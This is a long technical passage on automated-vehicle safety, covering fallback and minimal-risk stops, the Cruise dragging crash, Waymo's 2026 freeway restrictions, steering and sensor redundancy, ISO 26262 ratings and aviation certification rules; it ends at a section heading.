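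For an unplanned event, the system has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than 524 metres away. If the fog bank is 200 metres away, the ADS will still be driving when the car enters it. A Level 3 system therefore has to be able to drive for some seconds in the conditions that triggered the demand. SAE's definition of Level 3 relies on a person for the fallback, but the UN regulation also requires the car to be able to stop by itself if that person does nothing.

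The system must also check that the driver is available to take over. It monitors signs such as blinking, head movement and use of the controls, and must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have confirmed availability in the last 30 seconds. This check should catch a sleeping driver, but passing it is weaker evidence that a driver who has been watching a film will understand the traffic ten seconds later.

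Regulators are still discussing this weakness for the newer UN regulation on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in autumn 2026 that a vehicle should cancel the handover and stop if the user is not suitably engaged when time runs out.

### Level 4: choosing where to stop

A Level 4 car has to respond to changed conditions without a driver. If there is fog ahead, it can wait, slow down, take another route or leave at the next exit. If none of these is safe, it has to stop and reach a minimal risk condition.

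| Place | Advantage | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Off the road, such as a car park or quiet side street | Away from fast traffic | The car must keep driving with whatever problem it has |
| On the shoulder | Out of the traffic lanes | Lane changes on the way; fast traffic passing close by |
| In the lane | Needs the least further driving | Rear-end collisions; blocked traffic and emergency vehicles |

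The best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, the car can still drive at 45 mph, so it could reach an exit three kilometres away in two and a half minutes. A car that has lost its view to the side should not cross two lanes to reach a shoulder, and one that is losing its brakes may need back-up hardware just to stop where it is. The UN regulation requires the stop that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, and lists the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane as possible places, without ranking them in a fixed order.

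Stopping in the lane can be very dangerous in fog. Suppose the robotaxi stops on the freeway with visibility at 60 metres, and a human driver is following at 65 mph. That driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and travels 43.5 metres before braking. Even with hard braking at 7 m/s², the second car hits the first at about 55 mph. The robotaxi's own stopping calculation was correct, but it did not include the traffic behind.

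Level crossings, tunnels, blind bends and fire station entrances are also bad places to stop, for other reasons. Emergency officials in San Francisco had grown angry as Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly blocked their vehicles, Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Robotaxis there also shut down during a power outage, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

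After the stop, the car needs recovering. A Level 3 car usually has a driver aboard, and the UN regulation requires manual input before the car can move off after a minimum risk manoeuvre. A robotaxi may need a remote assistant's advice or a crew to fetch it. The rules for this stage are less settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of September 2026 included questions about what a vehicle must record and report after such a stop, and when it should deactivate the driving feature.

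### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The most serious known failure of this kind began with a collision rather than a change in the weather. A car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was driving in San Francisco with nobody aboard. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from an outside investigation that Cruise had commissioned.

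At 9:29 pm the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane first. The robotaxi sped up for the whole 2.6 seconds she was in that lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. Then oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

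The robotaxi's software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph, and its driver later fled. The impact put her in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres in front of it. The investigators calculated that the robotaxi could still have avoided her by braking at that moment. It sent the braking command about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel.

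The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. If it had stayed there, the woman would still have been badly hurt, but she would not have been dragged. It moved off again after about a twentieth of a second. The ADS had lost track of her and had misidentified the collision as a side impact, so it began to pull over towards a minimal risk condition with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The car finally stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which the ADS treated as a fault in the vehicle's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

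One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The car inferred the wrong situation and responded to it as designed. A second computer running the same software would presumably have made the same mistake.

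Cruise had reason to make its cars clear the lane by pulling over after a minor collision, since it had already been in conflict with the city over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. But the design didn't adequately account for the chance that the car had misread the collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided the dragging entirely by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. Waiting would leave some lanes blocked after minor collisions, but that seems well worth accepting.

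The outside investigators stressed that none of this would have happened without the hit-and-run driver. Cruise staff said it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Both points concern the first seconds of the crash. As for the pullover, the investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

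The morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the account in its follow-up report ten days after the crash.

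Regulators suspended Cruise's operations. The outside investigators called this a "self-inflicted wound" because of how the company had dealt with officials. Koopman recounts that Cruise shut down its public service for a long period, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. That November, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and run a safety compliance programme under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

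### Shrinking an ODD after release

An operator that finds a weakness in its cars can remove the conditions that cause trouble from the ODD while it works on a fix. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, did this several times in 2026.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on instead of stopping, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo changed its "approved scope of operation" the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The recall was a formal notice of a defect and did not require taking the cars to a garage.

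The restriction meant that Waymo no longer depended only on each car's response to water in front of it. But forecasts and maps are coarse, so they rule out many roads that turn out to be dry and can miss a blocked drain. In May, Waymo paused its Atlanta service after one of its cars stopped in flood water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

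Freeways proved harder for Waymo, which began offering public rides on them in November 2025. According to Baron, one of the company's engineering directors told reporters then that collisions are more severe on freeways, and that construction and police activity there can differ from those on city streets. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, and on 18 May seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the ADS had either failed to recognise the zones or given priority to avoiding other hazards.

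Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, and then recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and operational changes to keep cars out of planned closures. According to the filing, cars first returned to freeways on 25 June. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that passenger rides gradually returned in late July.

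Even after the repair, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, a procedure known as a traffic break. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from testing or operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo confirmed it had stopped commercial freeway rides in every market that had them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, and said the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries.

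A ban on all freeways is crude but easy to enforce, because the map shows which roads are freeways. A ban only on freeways with construction would have needed either a complete list of closures or cars that reliably recognise them, and Waymo had already tried to improve both. Koopman told reporters that the wider ban would disrupt airport trips most, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Some trips will move to surface streets, which are slower but have more pedestrians and junctions, so some of the risk will move there too.

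Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, a figure that Sataua cites alongside the ban. The two are compatible because the average over all of Waymo's driving can be good even if its cars badly handle one rare situation, such as a closed lane with road workers in it, where a single mistake could kill several people.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, CBS News reports. The condition, as announced, does not specify how many closures the cars must handle correctly first.

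## Redundant brakes, steering, power, computers and sensors

A robotaxi can pull onto the shoulder after a failure only if its steering, brakes, power supply and computer still work. In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup for much of this equipment. If the electric power steering cuts out, the steering wheel becomes harder to turn, but a steel shaft connects it to the front wheels and most people can still steer. If the brake booster fails, the driver can press the pedal harder.

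Some 2023 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars lost their power steering, according to The EV Report. Excess voltage could overstress components on the steering control unit's circuit board. Tesla recalled the cars and sent them new software, complaints declined, and NHTSA closed its investigation.

In a driverless car, an electric motor does all of the steering, so a fault that would make the wheel heavy for a human driver can leave the car with no steering. In *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that safety analyses of conventional steering and brakes often count an immediate return to manual control as a safe outcome, which works only if an attentive person is in the driver's seat.

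### After the first failure

Engineers classify systems by what they can still do after a fault. Brewer and colleagues call a system fail-safe if it detects any single electronic fault and moves to a safe state. With a driver present, power steering is fail-safe if it detects a fault, fades out its assistance and lights a warning lamp. A fail-operational system detects the first fault and keeps performing every safety-critical function. A fail-degraded system also keeps working, but with reduced performance and usually for a limited time. It might keep steering the car at no more than 30 mph until the car reaches a minimal risk condition.

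Engineers use these terms loosely, however. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) notes that publications on automated driving, and most automotive safety standards, use them without defining them. Schorn (2021) describes fail-operational systems as ones that keep working long enough for a person to take over or for the vehicle to reach a safe state. Other engineers would call such systems fail-degraded. Calling a car "fail-operational" therefore means little until the maker states which functions keep working after a failure, how well and for how long.

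A second computer does not automatically make a car fail-operational, or able to keep operating after a fault. If two computers produce different steering commands, comparing them does not show which is wrong, so the safe response is for both to give up control. With three computers, majority voting lets the two that agree override the third. Another option is a pair of computers that each check themselves for faults and stop sending commands if they find one, leaving the other in control. This takes two computers instead of three, but if a self-check misses a fault, the faulty computer will keep sending bad commands.

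The parts that carry out the computers' commands need backups as well. Having three computers does not help if the car's only steering motor burns out. Instead of fitting a second motor, a maker can have the car steer by braking the wheels on one side, which pulls it towards that side, but a fault in the brake electronics removes that backup.

### Rating the loss of steering

ISO 26262, the voluntary international standard on malfunctions in car electronics, includes a method for deciding how rigorously a maker must guard against a hazard. Analysts rate a range of driving situations in three ways and keep the worst result. One such situation might be a sudden loss of power steering on a main-road bend at 60 mph.

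Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A car that leaves the road at 60 mph could kill its occupants, so that event is rated S3.

Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, measures how often a car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, regardless of how often the part fails. Many trips include bends on fast roads, so E4 is reasonable.

Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, measures how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. A rating of C1 ("simply controllable") is plausible if the driver is attentive and the steering shaft works.

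The standard converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) with a lookup table. If none of the ratings is zero, the table amounts to adding up the three numbers.

| Severity + exposure + controllability | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D, the strictest |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM: ordinary quality management is enough |

The total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B. The three ratings are illustrative, but Brewer and colleagues also rated unintended loss of steering assistance ASIL B.

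Without a driver, controllability becomes C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable". The total rises to 10 and the hazard becomes ASIL D, even though the motor is no more likely to fail and the crash would be no worse. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard at the time on rating controllability at Levels 4 and 5. They chose C3 because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals and no rule required another system to step in.

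They rated an unexpected loss of automated lane centring in the same way, as ASIL B at Levels 1 and 2 with an engaged driver, and as ASIL D at Levels 3 to 5 and at Level 2 with an inattentive driver. By this measure, a Level 2 car with a distracted driver needs lane centring as dependable as a robotaxi's, although California does not require an automated-vehicle permit for Level 2 cars.

Controllability is a matter of judgement, which can change with the car. In a dissertation on steering safety, Salih proposed new measures of controllability to account for the growing weight of electric cars. Under those measures, the rating for a steering malfunction rose from ASIL B to ASIL C.

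### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Developing a complicated part to ASIL D is expensive because the level determines how thoroughly the maker must specify, review and test it. ISO 26262 therefore allows decomposition, in which a maker divides a requirement between two independent elements that can each meet it alone. NHTSA lists decomposition among the techniques carmakers use, alongside fault detection, plausibility checks and driver warnings.

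An ASIL D requirement can be split in these ways:

| One element | The other element |
|---|---|
| ASIL B(D) | ASIL B(D) |
| ASIL C(D) | ASIL A(D) |
| ASIL D(D) | QM(D) |

For example, a maker might use two steering motors, each with its own controller and power supply, and develop both to ASIL B(D), where the letter in brackets records the original level. The maker still has to show that the two are sufficiently independent, and the pair as a whole still has to meet the standard's ASIL D target for random hardware failures, which is fewer than one in 100 million hours.

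Two steering channels must guard against both wrong steering and lost steering, and these aims conflict. If the car shuts down its steering whenever the channels disagree, one faulty channel cannot steer it into oncoming traffic. But the car then loses its steering when either channel fails. If each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in an hour, the chance of losing steering in that hour is about 2 in 10,000. An attentive driver could cope with the shutdown. A driverless car has to work out which channel is faulty and keep the other running.

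### Failures that strike both channels

If the two channels fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

This is one in 100 million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. The chance becomes

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

The result is about 500 times worse, and almost all of it comes from the first term. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 15 hours a day, a car would lose both channels about once every four and a half years if the channels were independent, but about every three days with the shared cause.

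The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth paying for.

| Design | If failures are independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, 10⁻⁴ each, 5% shared | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A third channel, exposed to the same shared cause | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two better channels, 10⁻⁵ each, 5% shared | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels, 10⁻⁴ each, 0.5% shared | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

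A third channel adds almost no protection if whatever disables the first two also disables it. Removing 90% of the shared causes of failure helps as much as making both channels of a two-channel system ten times more reliable, and may well be cheaper.

Some shared causes are easy to overlook, because they lie outside the parts that the engineers duplicated.

| Shared cause | How it defeats both channels | Possible defence |
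|---|---|---|
| Power | Both draw on one battery or fuse box | Separate batteries and wiring |
| Software | Both run the same program with the same bug | A different, simpler program in the backup |
| Heat | One cooling loop serves both computers | Separate cooling, or a backup that can run hot |
| Dirt | Road spray covers neighbouring sensors | Cleaning systems and sensors in different places |
| Common supplier | Both circuit boards come from one faulty batch | A second supplier or a different design |

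A duplicate of Tesla's steering board might not have helped, for example, if the same excess voltage had reached both boards.

Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose each steering channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the car tests its second channel only once every 100 driving hours. A dead backup then goes undetected for 50 hours on average, so at any given moment there is a 0.5% chance that the backup is dead. The chance that the main channel fails in a given hour with no working backup is 10⁻⁴ × 0.005, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is 50 times the independent figure of 10⁻⁸, even though the failures share no cause. Frequent self-tests are a simple remedy, provided they exercise the backup properly.

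### What Waymo and Aurora have described

Waymo (2017) announced backups for steering, braking, power and computing when it released its first safety report, along with thousands of checks a second to diagnose faults. Its own account in Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo’s Backup Systems* adds some detail:

- Braking: a full second system takes over if the first fails, and either can stop the car.
- Steering: the drive motors are redundant, with independent controllers and separate power supplies.
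- Power: each critical driving system has an independent source.
- Collision avoidance: independent backup systems watch the road as well as the main software.

The separate collision-avoidance system is the most interesting of these, because a second set of brakes does not help if the main software fails to detect the need to brake.

Fox News reports that Waymo's newest computer has two halves that can each run the full driving workload in parallel, so one can take over if the other has a fault. Waymo's wider safety documentation describes a more limited backup, a secondary computer that brings the car to a safe stop if the primary one fails.

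Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, chose a specialised backup: a separate computer that can take over if the primary system fails. In January 2024, Aurora and its supplier Continental announced that they had finalised the design of this fallback system, which they intended for lorries that would enter mass production in 2027.

A backup computer that fully duplicates the main one can keep driving normally if the main one fails, which matters if the nearest safe place to stop is several miles away. But if both computers run the same software, they share its bugs. A smaller backup can run simpler software that engineers can test more thoroughly, though it may be able to do little more than find somewhere to stop. To judge which design is safer, an outsider would need to know which backups the vehicle has, how often each part fails, and what the main and backup systems have in common.

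### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

Companies developing driverless cars broadly agree that the cars need backup brakes and steering, but they disagree about sensors. Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo, Zoox and most others also use radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings.

Tesla argues that people drive by sight, so a sufficiently capable AI can too. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, says experts have always insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps, and that Tesla is proving them wrong. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla* reports his view that cameras alone can make autonomy safe, comfortable and affordable. Cost also has some effect on safety, because a system that is too expensive to deploy can't prevent crashes.

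Extra sensors also bring problems. Radar can react to harmless metal objects, such as a steel plate in the road. A car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle will miss fewer real obstacles but brake for more false ones, which risks a rear-end collision on a freeway. Brewer and colleagues noted that mixing cameras and radar adds complexity, because the system must compare different kinds of data to determine which sensor is at fault.

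Cameras work less well in darkness, glare and bad weather, which is one reason to add other sensors. Waymo (2026) says its experience over more than 200 million miles shows that driverless service at scale needs more than cameras. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice-president for onboard software, told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar are "an additional safety net".

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, disputes the comparison with human drivers. In *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech*, DeMattia quotes him as saying that human brains are more powerful than AI "because we understand". A person who sees a blurred shape beside a parked school bus can guess that it is a child. Koopman thinks cameras may eventually be enough but are not yet ready for round-the-clock driving on most roads, according to the Russian-language report *Нью-Джерси может запретить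 работу беспилотников Tesla из-за требований к сенсорам* (2026).

Waymo's crash record is good evidence that a car with cameras, lidar and radar can drive safely. It is much weaker evidence that the lidar and radar are responsible, because Waymo also uses detailed maps, chooses its service areas and supports its cars remotely. In July 2026, Tesla had only a small number of its camera-only cars running without a safety driver, mostly in Texas, so its record could not show whether cameras alone are enough. A better test would be to retrain Waymo's software for cameras alone, replay the same difficult trips through both versions, and compare what each fails to detect.

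For now, the case for multiple types of sensor seems stronger for a service that runs at night and in bad weather than for one that operates only in daylight on dry, slow streets. Tesla and Waymo also have commercial stakes in their positions, since Tesla has designed its Cybercab without lidar and Waymo has already paid for the extra hardware.

### Does the reliability of sensors multiply?

Some engineers make the stronger claim that the reliability of separate sensors multiplies. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, estimates that testing a complete system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. Testing two independent channels would take far less, because if each failed once in about 32,000 hours, both would fail together about once in a billion hours. A small fleet can drive 32,000 hours in a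 few weeks.

This argument holds only if each channel can work alone. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) contrasts two designs. The usual one combines camera, radar and lidar data into a single model of the surroundings. This makes the sensors redundant but not independent, because the model relies on all three. The alternative builds one channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar, so that either can drive the car if the other fails.

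The fused design may still detect more in normal conditions, because it can combine faint evidence from several sensors. Waymo (2026) says the cameras, radar and lidar in its sixth-generation system work together as "a unified system". The maker of such a system has to test how well the combined software drives when one kind of sensor is blocked or wrong, because it cannot simply multiply the sensors' failure rates.

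Even separate channels can make mistakes at the same time. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give an approximate formula for two channels with the same failure probability p:

chance that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two channels' errors. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With p = 10⁻⁴, two independent channels are 10,000 times less likely to both fail than a single channel is to fail. A correlation of 0.01 reduces that factor to about 100.

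Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday photographs, then measured how correlated their errors were. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks were trained on the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they were trained on separate images. Using different network designs made hardly any difference. At a correlation of 0.6, adding a second channel reduces the chance of failure by less than half.

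Gottschalk and colleagues also gave each network a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different direction, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation further, but not enough to support the multiplication argument. These were toy tasks, and they caution that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit. The experiment does show that training networks separately does not reliably make them independent.

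The Mobileye paper addresses part of this objection. It accepts that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that cameras miss objects while lidar detects objects that aren't there. If so, lidar could still detect a pedestrian the camera missed. But fog also weakens the returning laser pulses, so lidar can miss objects too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists other faults that can affect all three kinds of sensor, including dirt on the protective cover, a knock that shifts the sensor's alignment, and a crash in the software that transmits its data.

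Weather alone can create the correlation. Suppose a camera and a lidar each have a 10⁻⁵ chance of a dangerous miss in an hour of clear weather and a 10⁻² chance in fog, and that 1% of driving hours are foggy. Suppose also that their errors are completely independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor's average failure rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying the averages gives a joint failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The true figure is

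0.99 × (10⁻⁵)² + 0.01 × (10⁻²)² ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is more than 80 times worse, and nearly all of the risk comes from the foggy hours. If the ODD excludes fog, and the car reliably stays out of it, the joint rate falls to 10⁻¹⁰. In this example, excluding fog reduces the risk more than adding a third sensor with the same weakness would.

The shortcut assumes that the correlation is negligible. A maker could try to prove this with measurements, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that doing so would take roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

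Testers can at least look for shared weaknesses. Possenti and colleagues have released a free toolkit with 94 routines that add faults such as dirt, misalignment and lost data to recordings from cameras, lidar and radar, at four levels of severity. Developers can use it to check whether the car's software detects a faulty sensor, which many fusion systems do not do by themselves. The toolkit cannot show how often such faults happen on the road. It also cannot reveal every mistake that sensors and software make when they are working, which a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers.

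### Where the rules require redundancy

Few rules on automated driving require duplicate hardware. Most ask for a safe result and let the maker decide how to achieve it.

| Rule or standard | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey bill | Under consideration in July 2026 | Outright: cameras plus two other kinds of sensor |
| California's rules for driverless deployment | Binding | Outright for communications; otherwise a safety case |
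| UN Regulation No. 157, on stopping | Binding where adopted | A result: the car can stop even if the driver does nothing |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | A result: each hazard handled to its integrity level |
| ISO 19725, on steer-by-wire | Voluntary guidelines | Stresses redundant control paths and power, for manual driving only |

Under ISO 26262, a safety goal should describe what the system must achieve instead of naming a technology. For example, the goal could be "prevent the loss of steering", and fitting two steering motors would be one way to meet it. In practice, a maker probably could not meet an ASIL D requirement to keep steering without some kind of second channel.

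ISO's 2026 steer-by-wire guidelines are more explicit about hardware. They cover cars in which a cable replaces the steering shaft, and iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems* reports that they stress redundant control paths and power supplies. But they exclude automated steering, which needs a backup even more.

US federal safety standards protect people from the steering column in a crash, but NHTSA noted in its study of steer-by-wire that none sets a minimum performance for steering itself. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy includes a promise to issue a first notice on performance standards for automated driving, but the strategy is not binding.

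A New Jersey bill would require driverless vehicles to have a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail. Tesla objects that this amounts to a ban on its technology, and Popa (2026), in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*, agrees that the camera-only Robotaxi could not operate there without new hardware. Andrew Zwicker, the physicist and state senator who sponsors the bill, told reporters that it was about safety and not aimed at Tesla.

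An inspector could check compliance with the bill's sensor count by looking at the car, which is an advantage over a rule that depends on a long technical argument. But the quoted requirement counts kinds of sensor and doesn't address whether they share a point of failure. A car with cameras, lidar and radar could comply even if all three depended on one power supply, unless officials read the words "in the event of failure" to cover that case.

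## How aviation limits and certifies automation

Aviation regulators assess what any single failure could do to the aircraft, whereas an inspector under the New Jersey bill would count sensors. The regulators treat several failures with a shared cause as one failure. They have had decades to develop this approach, because airliners have been landing automatically in fog since the 1960s.

### Limits on the aircraft, the airline and the flight

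Until recently, aviation engineers had little use for the term ODD. Several older documents do parts of the same job.

| Document | What it limits | Nearest equivalent for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Flight manual | Speeds, weights, altitudes and uses of the autopilot for a type of aircraft | The ODD |
| Operations specifications | Where and how one airline may fly, for example in low visibility | The operator's permit |
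| Minimum equipment list | Which parts may be broken at departure | Company rules, if any |
| Extended twin-engine approval | How far from an airport a twin-engined aircraft may fly | None |

An aircraft's flight manual sets out its flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude, weight and manoeuvring load within which the manufacturer has shown the aircraft to be safe. US law requires pilots to stay within the manual's limits. These limits depend on each other, much as a robotaxi's speed limit is lower in rain. For example, a heavy aircraft stalls at a higher speed than a light one.

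Essential equipment has to work throughout this envelope. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how manufacturers of large airliners can show this. They should include any changes to the envelope that come with emergency procedures, as well as weather that crews can reasonably expect, such as turbulence and lightning. A manufacturer cannot avoid designing for lightning by leaving it out of the manual. A similar principle would stop a robotaxi maker from leaving fog out of its stated operating conditions while its cars kept driving in it.

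Operations specifications apply to the airline. Two airlines can fly identical aircraft, but only one may be approved to land in dense fog, because approval also depends on crew training and maintenance. The distinction between approving a vehicle and approving its operator has mattered less for robotaxi companies, which have mostly run their own fleets, but it would matter more if a maker sold driverless cars to many small operators.

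Flight crews use a minimum equipment list to determine whether an aircraft can leave with a known fault. The manufacturer can propose precautions to compensate for the fault, such as a limit on the number of flights before repair. A robotaxi operator could use the same approach for a broken side radar, perhaps by allowing the car to run for two days, only in daylight and on low-speed streets. Without such a list, depot staff have to decide that morning, under pressure from waiting customers.

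Extended twin-engine approval is the best aviation example of widening an operating limit in response to evidence. US rules long kept most twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport on one engine. In 1985 the FAA began approving longer distances for aircraft and airlines with good reliability records. Approval for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport requires the worldwide fleet to have no more than one in-flight engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours.

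At that rate, the chance that one of the two engines stops in a given hour is 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 6 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of losing both is therefore

4 × 10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ for each hour of flight

Multiplying the engines' failure probabilities gives the chance of losing both only if the engines fail independently. US maintenance rules help keep them independent by restricting airlines from having the same mechanic work on both engines during one visit, since the mechanic might make the same mistake twice.

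The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with approval to fly up to 180 minutes, at single-engine speed, from a diversion airport. The approval was based on extra testing instead of years of airline flying. With either basis for approval, the manufacturer knew what engine shutdown rate it had to meet. Waymo has no comparable figure to meet for its return to California's freeways.

### The rule on catastrophic failures

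Section 25.1309 of the US regulations is the main safety rule for the systems of large airliners. It requires a failure condition to be rarer the more harm it could do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching rule with the same number. The FAA rewrote its version in 2024, partly to bring the two closer together, according to its *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

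| Failure condition | Typical effect | Required rarity | Guideline per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, discomfort, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | 10⁻⁹ or less |

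The words in the third column are law, while the numbers are guidance. "Extremely improbable" means nobody expects the condition to occur during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left a budget of 10⁻⁷ an hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

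10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Both the 10% and the 100 were rough assumptions, so the result is less exact than it looks.

The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any one part will fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. It treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By this standard, if two steering motors in an automated vehicle shared a power supply, losing both because that supply failed would count as a single failure.

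The rule also limits hidden failures. Suppose the earlier car, whose two steering channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, tests its backup every 100 hours. Multiplying the failure rate by the time between tests gives 1 in 100. The FAA's guidance would limit that product to 1 in 1,000, so the car would have to test its backup every 10 hours. It would still not meet another part of the rule, which requires the chance of losing the remaining channel to be remote once the backup has failed. That means a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ an hour, a tenth of this channel's rate.

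Manufacturers also cannot average the risk in a dangerous condition with the risk in safer ones. The analysis for an aircraft designed to land in fog should usually assume that there is fog. In the earlier example of a camera and a lidar, the joint failure rate was about 10⁻⁶ an hour averaged over all driving, but 10⁻⁴ in the foggy hours alone. An analysis that followed aviation practice would use the higher figure for any car whose ODD included fog.

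Some equipment, such as wheel brakes, is exempt from this kind of analysis. The FAA considers the possible circumstances of a brake failure too varied to calculate, and under a separate rule, a single failure may at most double the braked stopping distance. A similar rule for robotaxis would be easy to write and test.

### Software that nobody can test completely

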